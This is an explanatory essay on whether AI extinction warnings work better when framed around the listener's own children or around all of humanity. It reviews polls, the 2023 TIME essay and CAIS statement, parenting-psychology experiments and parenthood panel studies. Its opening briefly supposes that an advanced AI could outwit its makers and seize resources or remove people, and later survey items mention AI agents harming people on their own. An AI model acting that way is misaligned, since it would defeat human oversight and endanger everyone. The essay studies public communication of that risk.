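# Warning people about AI extinction: "your children" or "all of humanity"

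## The two ways of putting the warning, and how they can be compared

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The argument for taking it seriously is that AI companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at almost every kind of thinking, and nobody yet has a dependable way to make such a system care about what people care about. A system that lacked this concern and could outwit its makers might, without malice, take the resources that people live on or remove people who stood in its way. Many people reject this argument, some because they expect machines always to do what their programmers intend, and others because they think the danger is a century away. But the heads of several leading AI companies and some of the most cited computer scientists alive have publicly endorsed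 the concern.

An own-children framing of the warning describes the danger AI poses to the listener's own children or grandchildren. A humanity framing describes the danger to the human species, or to everyone alive. Both describe the same event, since if everyone dies, the listener's children die too, but people may respond to the two framings differently.

### Two texts from 2023

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had worked on the dangers of AI for some twenty years. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and Yudkowsky thought that was far too little. He quotes an email from his partner, whose daughter Nina had lost a tooth. That same day, his partner had seen how well GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, did on standardized tests. Yudkowsky presents the email as an example of how people close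 to the subject talk in private. A childhood milestone brings them grief because they expect the child to die before adulthood. He then calls for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and says governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. He argues that politicians will agree to this only once they see that business as usual means "their own kids are going to die too".

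The essay is the best-known example of a child in an extinction warning, but most of it is about the whole species. Nina is in the writer's family, not the reader's, so a reader moved by the passage about her may be showing the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to respond more to one described person than to statistics about many. Only the line about the politicians' own kids is strictly an own-children framing.

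Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk alongside others that threaten whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was partly meant to show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry, which helps explain why it is so short and bare, since every added detail would have meant fewer signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

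Within days, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked US adults whether they agreed with the sentence. From 2,407 responses, it estimated that 59 percent of US adults agreed and 26 percent disagreed. It also estimated that half would put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15 percent or more, although the most common answer was about 1 percent.

Those figures are now out of date. In September 2026, amid public alarm over warnings about rogue AI agents, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two polls' questions differ too much to show a trend. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide to change because it compares 2023 with the present. Concern rose from 42 to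 61 percent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. A wording that suited the public in 2023 may therefore suit people less well today, or suit only some of them.

### What else changes with the wording

| | Time essay (the passage on Nina and what follows) | Center for AI Safety statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | One named girl, then everyone | Humanity, as "extinction" implies |
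| How many | One in the foreground, billions behind her | Everyone, without a number |
| How soon | Before a small child grows up | No date |
| Vividness | A tooth, an email, a parent's grief | Abstract nouns |
| Hazard | Smarter-than-human AI that nobody can control | "AI", with no mechanism |
| Request | A worldwide halt, by force if necessary | "A global priority" |

If readers of the essay came away more alarmed than readers of the statement, any row of the table could be the reason, and only the top row concerns whose death the text describes. The same is true if the essay put readers off. For example, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users include many people worried about AI, the thread *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* became largely an argument about airstrikes.

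The CAIS statement has the same problem in a milder form. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and colleagues sorted the reasons that 342 people gave for rejecting it. Of these people, 36 percent said other priorities mattered more, and many of them named climate change. 23 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent thought it was not yet a threat. Many objected to the comparison with other risks ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote). Replacing "extinction" with "the death of your children" would not address any of these complaints, and someone who objects to the nuclear comparison might have accepted a humanity framing that left it out.

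A child-centred message tends to draw attention away from the number of deaths, so that number needs separate attention. Scope sensitivity is how much a person's concern or willingness to pay grows with the number of lives at stake. Someone with no scope sensitivity would pay as much to prevent two deaths as to prevent eight billion. Experimenters test for scope sensitivity by varying only the number of victims.

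A fair comparison of the framings would use sentences that differ only in who dies. One might read, "Within twenty years, AI that its makers cannot control could kill your children." The other would end "could kill every human being." These sentences still differ in both the victims' relationship to the reader and the number of deaths, because a reader can take the first to mean two or three deaths. A third version, "could kill your children, along with everyone else", separates the two by mentioning the reader's children while keeping the number at everyone. "Your children" also doesn't apply to people without children. An experimenter can leave them out and learn only about parents, or write "the children in your life" and test a weaker phrase. Several groups have tested AI warnings against one another, but no one appears to have published a test that keeps the AI catastrophe fixed and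 varies only whose death the message describes.

### Harm to children now, and extinction

Some warnings about AI and children have nothing to do with extinction. "Chatbots are harming children now" is a claim about products on sale, which journalists, courts and researchers can check against actual cases. The natural remedies are age limits, parental controls and company liability. "AI could kill your children along with everyone else" is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, and its remedies are limits on what laboratories may build. An age limit on companion chatbots would not restrain a dangerous system inside a company's own data centre.

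People can believe that AI is already causing harm without believing that it could cause extinction. One respondent to Rethink Priorities cited the controversy over Replika, a companion chatbot, as a real harm, but dismissed the extinction threat in the same answer because, in their view, AI was not intelligent enough to make its own decisions. The Center for AI Safety's press release also treated the two separately, calling for action on harms that people already feel and for foresight about more advanced systems. The public is also more concerned about some AI hazards than others. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. So when a warning about chatbots and teenagers wins support for a law, that is little evidence about an own-children framing of extinction, because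 the hazard changed along with the victims.

In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical to voters who do not see the effects in their own lives. If he is right, a parent who has watched a chatbot upset a child might listen more readily to a warning about extinction. But the parent might instead conclude that the problem is bad apps and that an age limit has dealt with it. Both reactions seem plausible, and Jain's argument does not show which is more likely.

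### Four outcomes, loosely connected

"Works better" can mean at least four things. A message may stir emotion, such as fear or grief. It may raise concern, a more settled judgement that the problem is serious. It may raise policy support, meaning stated agreement with a law or government measure. Or it may lead to costly behaviour, an act that takes the participant's money or effort, such as giving away a bonus that the study paid. These range roughly from reactions that take no money or effort to acts that do, and it would be natural to assume that a message that stirs emotion will also increase the other three.

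Emotional reactions to a warning and support for policy often do not go together. Reactions to the Time essay illustrate this, though only anecdotally. One commenter in the *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* thread reported breaking down in tears. Another had shown the essay to four friends outside the field, one of whom found it overwrought but still thought that safeguards made sense. That friend supported safeguards either without sharing the essay's emotion or in spite of it.

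Larger surveys show the same loose link between agreeing with the warning and worrying about it. In 2023, 59 percent of US adults agreed with the extinction statement, but Rethink Priorities estimated that 68 percent worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. It also cautioned that agreement with the statement might not carry over to specific policies. The gap remained in May and June 2026, when The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. The September alarm does not seem to have closed the gap. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*), and an AP-NORC survey put living costs well ahead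 of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

This is partly because each rung brings in a new consideration. People who worry about AI may worry more about rent. Support for a law depends on whether people think it would work and what they think it would cost, and even frightened people can prefer a mild measure. Most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found, yet most want to slow its development rather than stop it. Giving up money or an evening is a further step.

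A comparison also needs an outcome that leaves room for answers to change. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86 percent of Americans already support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if development slows as a result. No message can add more than 14 points to that, so a study that used this question might find the two framings equal only because nearly everyone already agreed. Voters' priorities or donations leave far more room for a difference to show.

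The wording of the policy question matters too. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, asked several questions in more than one form, and support for AI oversight ranged from 78 percent in the most popular form to 59 percent in the least. According to the Institute, the least popular form was about national-security testing of the most capable models, so the proposed policy seems to have changed along with the wording. Support varied by 19 points without any warning message, which is a good reason not to compare one team's result for children with another team's result for humanity.

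### How an experiment settles it

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by showing different people different texts and asking them all the same questions. Suppose 1,000 people sign up for a study, and a computer randomly assigns 500 to read a message about their own children and 500 to read one about humanity. Random assignment puts roughly equal shares of parents, worriers and Democrats in each group, so any difference in the answers must come from the text or from luck. A careful study also includes a control group, whose members read nothing or something unrelated. Without one, the researchers could learn whether one framing worked better than the other, but not whether either worked better than no warning.

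Everyone then rates their support for a limit on AI training from 0 to 100. The own-children group averages 64 and the humanity group 60. Whether four points is a lot depends on how much ratings vary from person to person, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 20, about two-thirds of people typically fall within 20 points of their group's average, and the gap between the groups is a modest 4/20, or 0.2 SD. A random person from the own-children group would then give a higher rating than a random person from the humanity group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

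The four-point difference is also uncertain because of chance. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Here it runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the own-children message probably helped. With 50 people in each group and the same averages, it would run from about −4 to 12 points. Because that range includes zero, the researchers would not be able to tell which message had done better.

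Preregistration guards against a different error, mistaking chance results for real effects. Before collecting any data, the researchers publish their hypothesis and the analysis they intend to run. Otherwise, with four outcomes and five subgroups, they would have twenty comparisons to choose from, and about one in twenty passes the customary threshold for significance even when there is no real effect. A report that own-children messages work "among mothers over 40" deserves more trust if the researchers named that group in advance.

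A survey of American attitudes to AI shows that changing a word can have little effect. It asked 2,000 people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management, choosing the version at random with equal probability (*Appendix B*). People who read "robots" agreed less than people who read "AI", with a difference of −0.09 points on the answer scale and a confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.01 (*Appendix C*). Even a sample of that size could not establish that the noun mattered. If the effects of "your children" and "everyone" differ by only 0.1 SD, a study would need about 1,600 readers for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

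## What thinking as a parent does to judgement: theory and laboratory experiments

Because there is no direct comparison of the two framings, the case for naming the listener's children starts from theory. Kin selection, the parental care motive, the legacy motive and psychological distance each give a reason to expect such a message to work. These reasons differ, and so do their predictions about how the message would affect people without children. Psychologists have also run experiments that prompt people to think as parents and then measure how they judge dangers, strangers and wrongdoing. The early results were striking, but later ones have made it much less clear how thinking as a parent affects these judgements.

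### Reasons to expect it to work

Kin selection is the theory that evolution can favour costly help to relatives because relatives carry copies of the helper's genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed it as the rule that a tendency to help spreads when rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how far the two share genes beyond what any two members of the population would share. It is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild or a niece, and about zero for a stranger. If helping costs the helper one offspring, the tendency spreads when the help gives a child more than two extra offspring or a niece more than four, but no gain to a stranger is large enough.

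The rule describes which feelings evolution would tend to produce, and parents do not need to calculate it. It predicts fierce concern for one's own children and little for distant strangers. It does not directly favour the own-children framing, because the same children die under either wording, so r and b do not change. The wording can matter only by bringing the child to mind. On this theory, people without children should respond to a threat to a niece or younger brother, but hardly at all to a threat to "children" in general.

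In an experiment that bears on that prediction, Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2013, *Stranger danger*) asked 609 married Americans to imagine that an unfamiliar man had followed them through a dark parking lot. Some parents imagined their own young child beside them, and others imagined a neighbour's four-year-old. Everyone then estimated the man's height, build and muscles. Earlier research had found that people imagine a man as bigger and more muscular the more danger he poses. Kin selection implies that parents should imagine him as larger when their own child is there, but the two groups of parents did not differ reliably. The groups had 130 and 159 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about a third of an SD. Most Americans also think that an adult should protect any child in their charge, which could hide an effect of kinship. Still, the result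 suggests that replacing "your children" with "the children in your life" may weaken a warning less than a strict reading of Hamilton's rule implies.

The parental care motive, the drive to protect and nurture children, fits that result better. Hofer, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Does Caring Breed Contempt?*, say that children, and even childlike things such as kittens, activate it in parents and non-parents alike. Its protective side should make people more alert to danger and less willing to take risks. A message about threatened children should therefore raise concern among parents and, to a lesser degree, everyone else. Fessler and colleagues found some sign of this. Non-parents who imagined the neighbour's child beside them rated the stranger as more threatening than non-parents who imagined being alone.

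It is uncertain how much weaker the motive is in people without children. Hofer and colleagues cite earlier work in which parents scored one standard deviation higher than non-parents on a questionnaire about tenderness towards children and readiness to defend them. But in their own two samples that included many parents, 648 people in total, the correlation between having children and scoring high was only 0.05. A campaign that assumes only parents will care about a child in danger could overlook a large part of its audience.

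The legacy motive is the wish to leave something good behind and be remembered well for it. Children are one kind of legacy, but so are pupils, books, a business or a town's park, so this motive should also move people who never had children. Climate researchers have tried to stir it by asking people how they want future generations to remember them. For extinction, though, the motive doesn't clearly favour the own-children framing, because if everyone dies, nobody is left to read the books or remember their author. It also fits short deadlines poorly, because a legacy is what remains after one's own death, and a warning that AI could kill everyone within ten years threatens most listeners while they are still alive. The parental care motive doesn't have this problem, since a child who is six today would still be a child or a teenager when the danger arrives.

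Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think of distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. "Humanity" is a very abstract victim, while parents can easily picture their own son or daughter. Mentioning the listener's children shortens the social distance, and it can also shorten the distance in time if the message ties the danger to, say, the year a child would leave school. It gives the listener no new reason to think the event likely, and the lack of such a reason was one of the most common objections to the 2023 extinction statement. The theory also gives children no special place, so a story about the listener's own life should work as well as one about their child, and would work for everybody, including people without children.

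### Reasons to expect it to fail

Both framings ask people to think about death, which many would rather not do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against campaigning on extinction partly for this reason. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world and push the reminder away. They infer that most of the public will dismiss a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" soon after noticing it.

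This argument draws on research on other subjects, such as families' reluctance to talk about dying in cancer care, and does not show that people dismiss AI warnings for this reason. It also does not settle which framing is worse. Mentioning readers' children might turn their attention away from their own deaths, but many parents would find their child's death harder to think about, and so have more reason to stop reading. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people who already work on AI safety are unusually able to take in such messages and stay effective. If so, the people who write extinction warnings are poor judges of how parents will react to them.

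A further objection in the same paper is that people engage more readily with information that connects to their own experience, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. "Your daughter" connects only the victim to a parent's experience, so the parent may still be unable to picture what is supposed to kill her.

Warning parents about their own children may also make them feel helpless. Parents can put a gate across the stairs or take away a phone, but they can do nothing at home about a training run in a company's data centre. The warning raises the stakes without giving them any more power to act, and people who see no way to act may protect themselves by disbelieving the threat or changing the subject. If so, the damage should depend heavily on what the message asks for. "Your children could die" should be more effective when followed by a request to call a legislator about a particular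 bill than when it stands alone. It should also be more effective if the listener believes the bill would work, which takes separate persuasion.

The urge to protect one's own children may also make people wary of outsiders rather than of AI. Many extinction warnings call for policies that depend on some trust in outsiders. A worldwide halt to large training runs, for example, needs governments, including hostile ones, to accept inspections and keep promises. If a message about the listener's children makes foreigners seem more threatening, the listener may prefer that their own country build the dangerous system first. Experimenters have looked for this increased distrust of outsiders, but never with AI as the subject.

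### Reminding people that they are parents

Eibach and Mock (2011), in *The vigilant parent*, tested whether parents judge danger differently when reminded that they are parents. According to Fessler and colleagues, the reminder was only a question about whether participants were parents, which some of them answered before giving their judgements. In the first study, reminded parents saw more risk in the world and made more cautious choices than parents without the reminder. In the second, they trusted strangers less and made less trusting decisions in imaginary money games.

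For anyone writing a warning, the most useful finding is that parents who got no reminder saw no more danger than people without children did. This suggests that parents become more fearful only when something reminds them of their children, as a warning that mentions them might. Evidence from outside the laboratory fits this only in part. *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (2015), which followed a large representative sample over time, found that people become markedly more averse to risk from about two years before they become parents, even though no experimenter had prompted them. The change was largest shortly after the birth, however, when parents are likely to be thinking about their child anyway.

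Eibach and Mock's experiments were an easier test of the idea than AI warnings would be in one respect, because they measured ratings and hypothetical choices rather than support for a law. But they were also a harder test, because the reminder of parenthood never said that anything threatened the children. It could work only if thinking as a parent changed how people judged dangers that had little to do with their children, such as extreme sports or crime. An extinction warning doesn't depend on this because it names the child as a victim.

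*We Take Care of Our Own* (2014), by the psychologists Michael Gilead and Nira Liberman, reports three studies, with 866 participants in total, on whether thinking about caregiving increases bias against out-groups, meaning groups to which the participant does not belong. In one study, 450 Americans, most of them without children, rated their attitudes to Arab Americans. Some had first thought about a threat from that group and others about a natural disaster. Thinking about caregiving increased prejudice when the out-group itself seemed to be the threat.

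That condition matters for AI because a system that escapes its makers' control is more like a natural disaster than a hostile people. On Gilead and Liberman's account, warning parents about such a system should do little to set them against foreigners. A warning that a rival country's AI will kill their children, however, contains the kind of out-group threat that produced the bias. Campaigners who want an international agreement would be wise to avoid combining the two warnings, although findings about attitudes towards Arab Americans are only weak evidence about attitudes towards a treaty.

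Cheon and Esposito (2020), in *Brief Exposure to Infants Activates Social and Intergroup Vigilance*, tested whether seeing a baby makes people more vigilant when nobody mentions a threat. They showed 404 Americans the faces of infants, men, women or puppies. Seeing infants made no overall difference to how dangerous people thought the world was, to their political values or to their bias against other groups. In a second experiment, with 253 White participants at an Italian university, those who saw White infants showed more bias against undocumented immigrants than those who saw Arab infants, by 0.41 SD. But the test across all four sets of pictures fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheon and Esposito also measured attitudes towards several groups and several kinds of belief, which gave them many chances to find a difference, so one gap of this size is weak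 evidence.

### What happened when researchers tried again

Eibach and two other colleagues had already used Eibach and Mock's reminder in a 2009 experiment. Parents who had just answered the question about parenthood judged odd but harmless behaviour, such as a woman having horns fixed to her skull, more harshly. Hofer and colleagues point out that the experiment had only 34 parents. If half of them got the reminder, the study could reliably detect only an effect of nearly a full SD, and significant effects from samples that small tend to be exaggerated. The reminder had no effect on how the parents judged shoplifting.

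Nicholas Kerry and Damian Murray later gave the reminder to 350 American parents. PsyPost reported that it did not make them more socially conservative, and Hofer and colleagues add that it did not make them judge breaches of loyalty, authority or purity more severely. This is a serious failure for the reminder because the study had ten times as many parents as the 2009 experiment, although the questions were different.

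Kerry and a larger team then tried stronger prompts, in research published in 2022 that Taylor (2022) covered for *Fortune*. In the first experiment, 376 American students, almost none of them parents, looked at pictures of children or of leisure pursuits. A second experiment had 1,924 participants. Thinking about childcare increased social conservatism, but only among people who engaged strongly with the task. This greatly weakens the result, because researchers can randomly assign who sees the pictures but not who warms to them, and people who warm to pictures of children may differ from the rest in many other ways. The team's much larger surveys, one of them covering more than 400,000 people, found that parents around the world tend to be more socially conservative, but such surveys cannot show that thinking about children makes people more conservative.

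Hofer and colleagues made the most thorough attempt. In six of their seven experiments, some people wrote about a time they had looked after a baby or young child, and others wrote about something else, such as a class project or a happy moment from their own childhood. In two of these, participants then talked about the memory with the experimenter for three minutes. In the other experiment, people looked at abandoned kittens and puppies or, for comparison, abandoned furniture. Everyone then rated how wrong various acts were, including a chef not washing his hands after using the bathroom.

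Across the seven experiments, with about 1,500 participants in total, thinking as a parent raised condemnation of potentially harmful acts by an estimated 0.06 SD (95 percent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.17). For harmless but odd acts, the estimate was −0.04 SD. These intervals are consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as the early studies implied. Detecting a 0.06 SD gain in support for AI limits would require more than 4,000 readers per message.

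Nearly all the participants in six of the experiments were childless students, but the seventh included 150 parents, and they responded no differently. The prompts also seem to have partly worked. When the team coded the essays from one experiment, those about childcare contained more caring behaviour and, on a rather unreliable coding, more tenderness. However, people who scored high on the questionnaire about tenderness and protectiveness did judge harmful acts more harshly, with a correlation of 0.26. Perhaps a lasting parental disposition affects judgement and a few minutes of reminiscence do not, or perhaps people who score high are strict for some other reason. Hofer and colleagues leave both possibilities open and also suspect that the parental care motive is harder to activate in a laboratory than motives such as disgust.

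None of these failures came from repeating Eibach and Mock's experiment on risk or Gilead and Liberman's on out-groups. Both findings still stand, but closely related ones did not hold up, which should lower confidence in these two. It seems reasonable to expect that naming someone's children will make a danger feel more serious for a while, but much less reasonable to expect a parental mood to change that person's wider judgements about what is right or what governments should do. An AI warning therefore has to make the connection to policy explicit.

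### Feeling close to a danger and supporting a policy

The best recent evidence on that connection comes from research on psychological distance. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with a system that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. Participants first told the system a little about themselves. It then wrote an opening that suited their circumstances, and they continued the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or ignoring the short continuations it offered.

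The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. In the first group's story, cuts to a programme that trains medical specialists had left the participant waiting 14 months for an appointment. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer had been cured by a new therapy, and a third used the same writing system for something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, had the same design. Its story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the participant's day, and the second group read an expert-written account of such an attack. All participants then answered questions about their attitudes to the issue and how close it felt to their own lives. The effects, in SDs, were as follows.

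| Personal story compared with | Felt closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding: unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security: expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security: unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Satellites and science funding came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but writing about satellites had a larger effect on support. About 65 percent of the time, someone who had written about satellites would show more supportive attitudes than someone who had read the expert's account, compared with about 55 percent for science funding. Closeness and policy support can therefore change by different amounts, and a campaigner who measured only how personal a danger feels would have judged the two sets of stories equally successful.

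Ashkinaze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. Among participants who knew little about science funding, the personal story moved attitudes 0.32 SD more than the expert's story did, but among those who knew more it barely moved them. Some of the gap between 0.16 and 0.54 may also come from better questions in the second experiment. The first had only two attitude questions, one of which was about how much participants had personally benefited from American science. The second had seven, including whether participants would vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security.

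AI probably resembles both subjects in some ways. Large majorities already support regulating it in general, so a message that makes the danger feel closer may have as little room to change opinions as it did with science funding. Few people have a settled view on how much computing power a company should be allowed to use for a training run, so the satellite result seems a better guide to that question.

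Participants' complaints about their stories suggest that imagining a personal predicament can distract people from policy. About 13 percent of the complaints in the science experiment came from people who had become absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a public question. In the satellite experiment, 17 percent of complaints were that the story showed a disrupted life without explaining how the attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. The same could happen to a parent who spends several minutes imagining a daughter's death and none considering what a limit on AI training would do. Disbelief was a more common complaint about the satellite story, at 37 percent, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Attitudes still moved more in that experiment, so readers' disbelief does not prove that a grim scenario has failed.

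Participants answered all the attitude questions minutes after they finished writing, and nobody followed up with them later. They also spent six minutes on their stories, whereas a slogan gets a few seconds of attention, so the figures are best read as a rough upper limit on how much a short message could increase closeness.

The stories were about the participants themselves and their own appointments, payments and journeys. The experiments did not test stories in which the danger falls on the participant's child. The only child in the design was the girl in the expert-written story about cancer. The estimates imply that reading about her raised support for science funding no more than writing about a celebrity did, although one might have expected her to persuade people because of the identifiable victim effect. However, she was a stranger's child, and her story ended happily. The system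 takes its scenario and opening questions from a plain text file, so researchers could ask participants about their own children and make one of those children the main character without building anything new.

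## Whether parents worry more than other people: surveys and long-running panels

If love for one's own children drives concern about distant dangers, becoming a parent should make people more concerned. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI. Researchers in four countries have tested it for climate change and the environment, where the worst harm also lies in the children's future. Most found that having a child changes people's concern very little.

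### Why one survey is not enough

In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that American parents of children under 18 were more hopeful about AI than other adults. Forty-four percent of these parents expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27 percent of other adults. Twelve percent of the parents had a great deal of trust in AI's ability to make ethical decisions, compared with 4 percent of other adults. These differences may have more to do with age than with having children, because most parents of under-18s are between about 25 and 55, whereas the other adults include nearly all retired people.

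Worry about extinction also varies with age. In an older poll, YouGov found that adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Suppose that 60 percent of under-30s worry, 45 percent of people aged 30 to 64 and 30 percent of older people, and that having children makes no difference. About 45 percent of parents of schoolchildren would then worry, because nearly all of them are in the middle group. They would seem less worried than childless people in their twenties and more worried than retired people whose children have left home, but only because of their ages.

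Differences in income, religion and politics also complicate the comparison. Parents tend to be more socially conservative than other people, for example, and American conservatives worry less than liberals about AI ending humanity. Statisticians can adjust only for differences that the survey measured. In *The More The Worse*, Kim and Roh (2025) used American surveys from 2016, 2018 and 2020. They found that fathers and high-income parents with few children supported environmental policies more than their childless counterparts did, but that support fell as families grew. Among mothers and low-income parents, support fell with every child. Kim and Roh think that the burden of childcare gradually outweighs the legacy motive. But people with four children may also differ from people with one in ways that the surveys didn't measure.

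Worry may also affect who becomes a parent. *Are Environmental Concerns Deterring People from Having Children?* (2022) reported preliminary evidence that it does. *Too Worried about the Environment to Have Children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2023) found that in the British data, people unconcerned about the environment were about 60 percent more likely than concerned people to have a child over the next six years. In Germany, Peters and colleagues found such a link only among people born before 1970. Where the link exists, people who become parents tend to be less worried beforehand, which could hide a real rise in concern after the birth.

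A panel study avoids much of this by interviewing the same people repeatedly. Suppose 50 percent of people who are about to have a first baby call climate change urgent, and 56 percent do so two years later. Among people who have no baby, the figure rises from 40 to 44 percent over the same period. News and weather presumably affected both groups, so researchers subtract the 4-point rise from the 6-point rise and attribute the remaining 2 points to the birth. The initial gap between the groups does not matter, because researchers compare each group with its own earlier answers. The method cannot remove the effects of other changes that come with the baby, such as a marriage or a bigger house, although researchers can adjust for the ones they have measured.

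### What changes after a birth

*The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) compared the answers that 18,176 people in a representative UK panel gave in 2009–10 and again in 2012–13. In between, 1,656 of them had a baby, 740 for the first time. The questions covered three attitudes, such as whether people wanted to do more for the environment, and how often they did 11 things, from switching off lights to taking fewer flights.

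The researchers made 56 comparisons, covering 14 questions and four overlapping groups of parents, so they used a stricter threshold for significance. Among new parents as a whole, no attitude became reliably greener, and parents became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to take public transport or to share a car. These three habits fell by 0.11 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The only reliable increase was among 441 first-time parents who had cared more than average about the environment beforehand. Their desire to live a greener life rose by 0.09 points on a three-point scale, but their habits did not reliably change.

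A baby needs a warm house and is hard to take on a bus, so the declines may reflect the demands of childcare rather than less concern. None of the 14 questions was about government policy. Supporting a limit on AI training takes no time or money from parents, so car sharing is a poor guide to whether they would support one.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, asked about beliefs and willingness to make sacrifices as well as behaviour. They followed 23,027 New Zealanders between 2009 and 2015, recorded 1,522 births and preregistered their main analysis. These were the estimated changes after a birth:

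| Answer | Change (SD) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Humans cause climate change | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Willing to sacrifice living standards for the environment | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.04 |
| Have made such sacrifices | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Willing to change daily routine for the environment | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.20 |
| Have changed daily routine | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

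Every interval includes zero, and mothers and fathers did not reliably differ. Belief that climate change is real rose by about 0.06 SD a year across the whole sample, so one year of ordinary change in public opinion seems to have had a larger effect than having a baby.

Milfont and colleagues calculated that they had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.08 SD, but some of their intervals look too wide for that. For example, willingness to change daily routines could have risen by as much as 0.2 SD. Their sample also included only about 400 first births. First-time parents became 0.09 SD more convinced that climate change is real, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

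Both panels followed parents for only a few years, so they could have missed a rise in concern as the child gets older. Zoch and Kapelle (2025), in *From parenthood to planet care?*, looked for a later rise in yearly German interviews from 1984 to 2020. They tracked parents from two years before a birth to ten years after it, and their analysis of environmental concern covered 12,198 people and 3,746 births. The share of parents who were very concerned about the environment or climate change fell by up to two percentage points around the birth, then returned to roughly its old level. All of these changes were smaller than 0.05 SD. In the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns?*, Zoch attributes the dip to daily life with a newborn pushing such issues into the background.

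These averages combine opposite changes among mothers and fathers. Mothers became slightly more concerned about the environment and fathers slightly less, while the reverse happened with climate change. Zoch suggests that dirty water and litter affect family life directly, while men pay more attention to the economic and political crises that climate change may bring, but the data cannot show whether this is the reason. Either way, campaigners should not assume that mothers will be the most receptive audience for a warning about a distant danger.

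The same German survey also shows how a one-off comparison can mislead. Peters and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, followed 1,302 people for at least twenty years. Older parents seemed more worried about the environment than childless people of the same age, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's answers over time. They think lasting differences between people who do and do not have children probably explain the original difference. *A Comprehensive Test of the Green Parenthood Effect*, which reports five studies with 49,164 participants, also found no reliable link between parenthood and environmental attitudes.

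The main evidence on the other side comes from *Valuing the Future* (2024), which analysed the answers that 9,500 American adults gave in 2010, 2012 and 2014, matching people who became parents with similar people who did not. Having a first child raised the share who thought climate change required immediate action by 4.3 percentage points. The effect lasted about two years and then began to fade. The study found no sign that future parents' views were changing before the birth. But only 187 people became parents, so 4.3 points amounts to about eight of them.

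The American result may be a fluke, since the German analysis included twenty times as many births and found almost nothing. But the British, New Zealand and German researchers asked about habits, beliefs, sacrifices and worry, whereas the American question was about whether society should act. Parents who are too busy to cycle to work or think much about the climate might still want the government to deal with it. That would be encouraging for anyone seeking parents' support for AI laws, but eight people are weak evidence for it.

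The panels' findings on concern are consistent enough to count against the idea that having children naturally leads people to protect the distant future. They give campaigners little reason to expect parents to be especially alarmed about AI before anyone has spoken to them. AI may be different, because some warnings about it concern the next ten years, while climate warnings often concern the second half of the century. New parents may think about the year their child starts secondary school even if they have no time to think about 2080.

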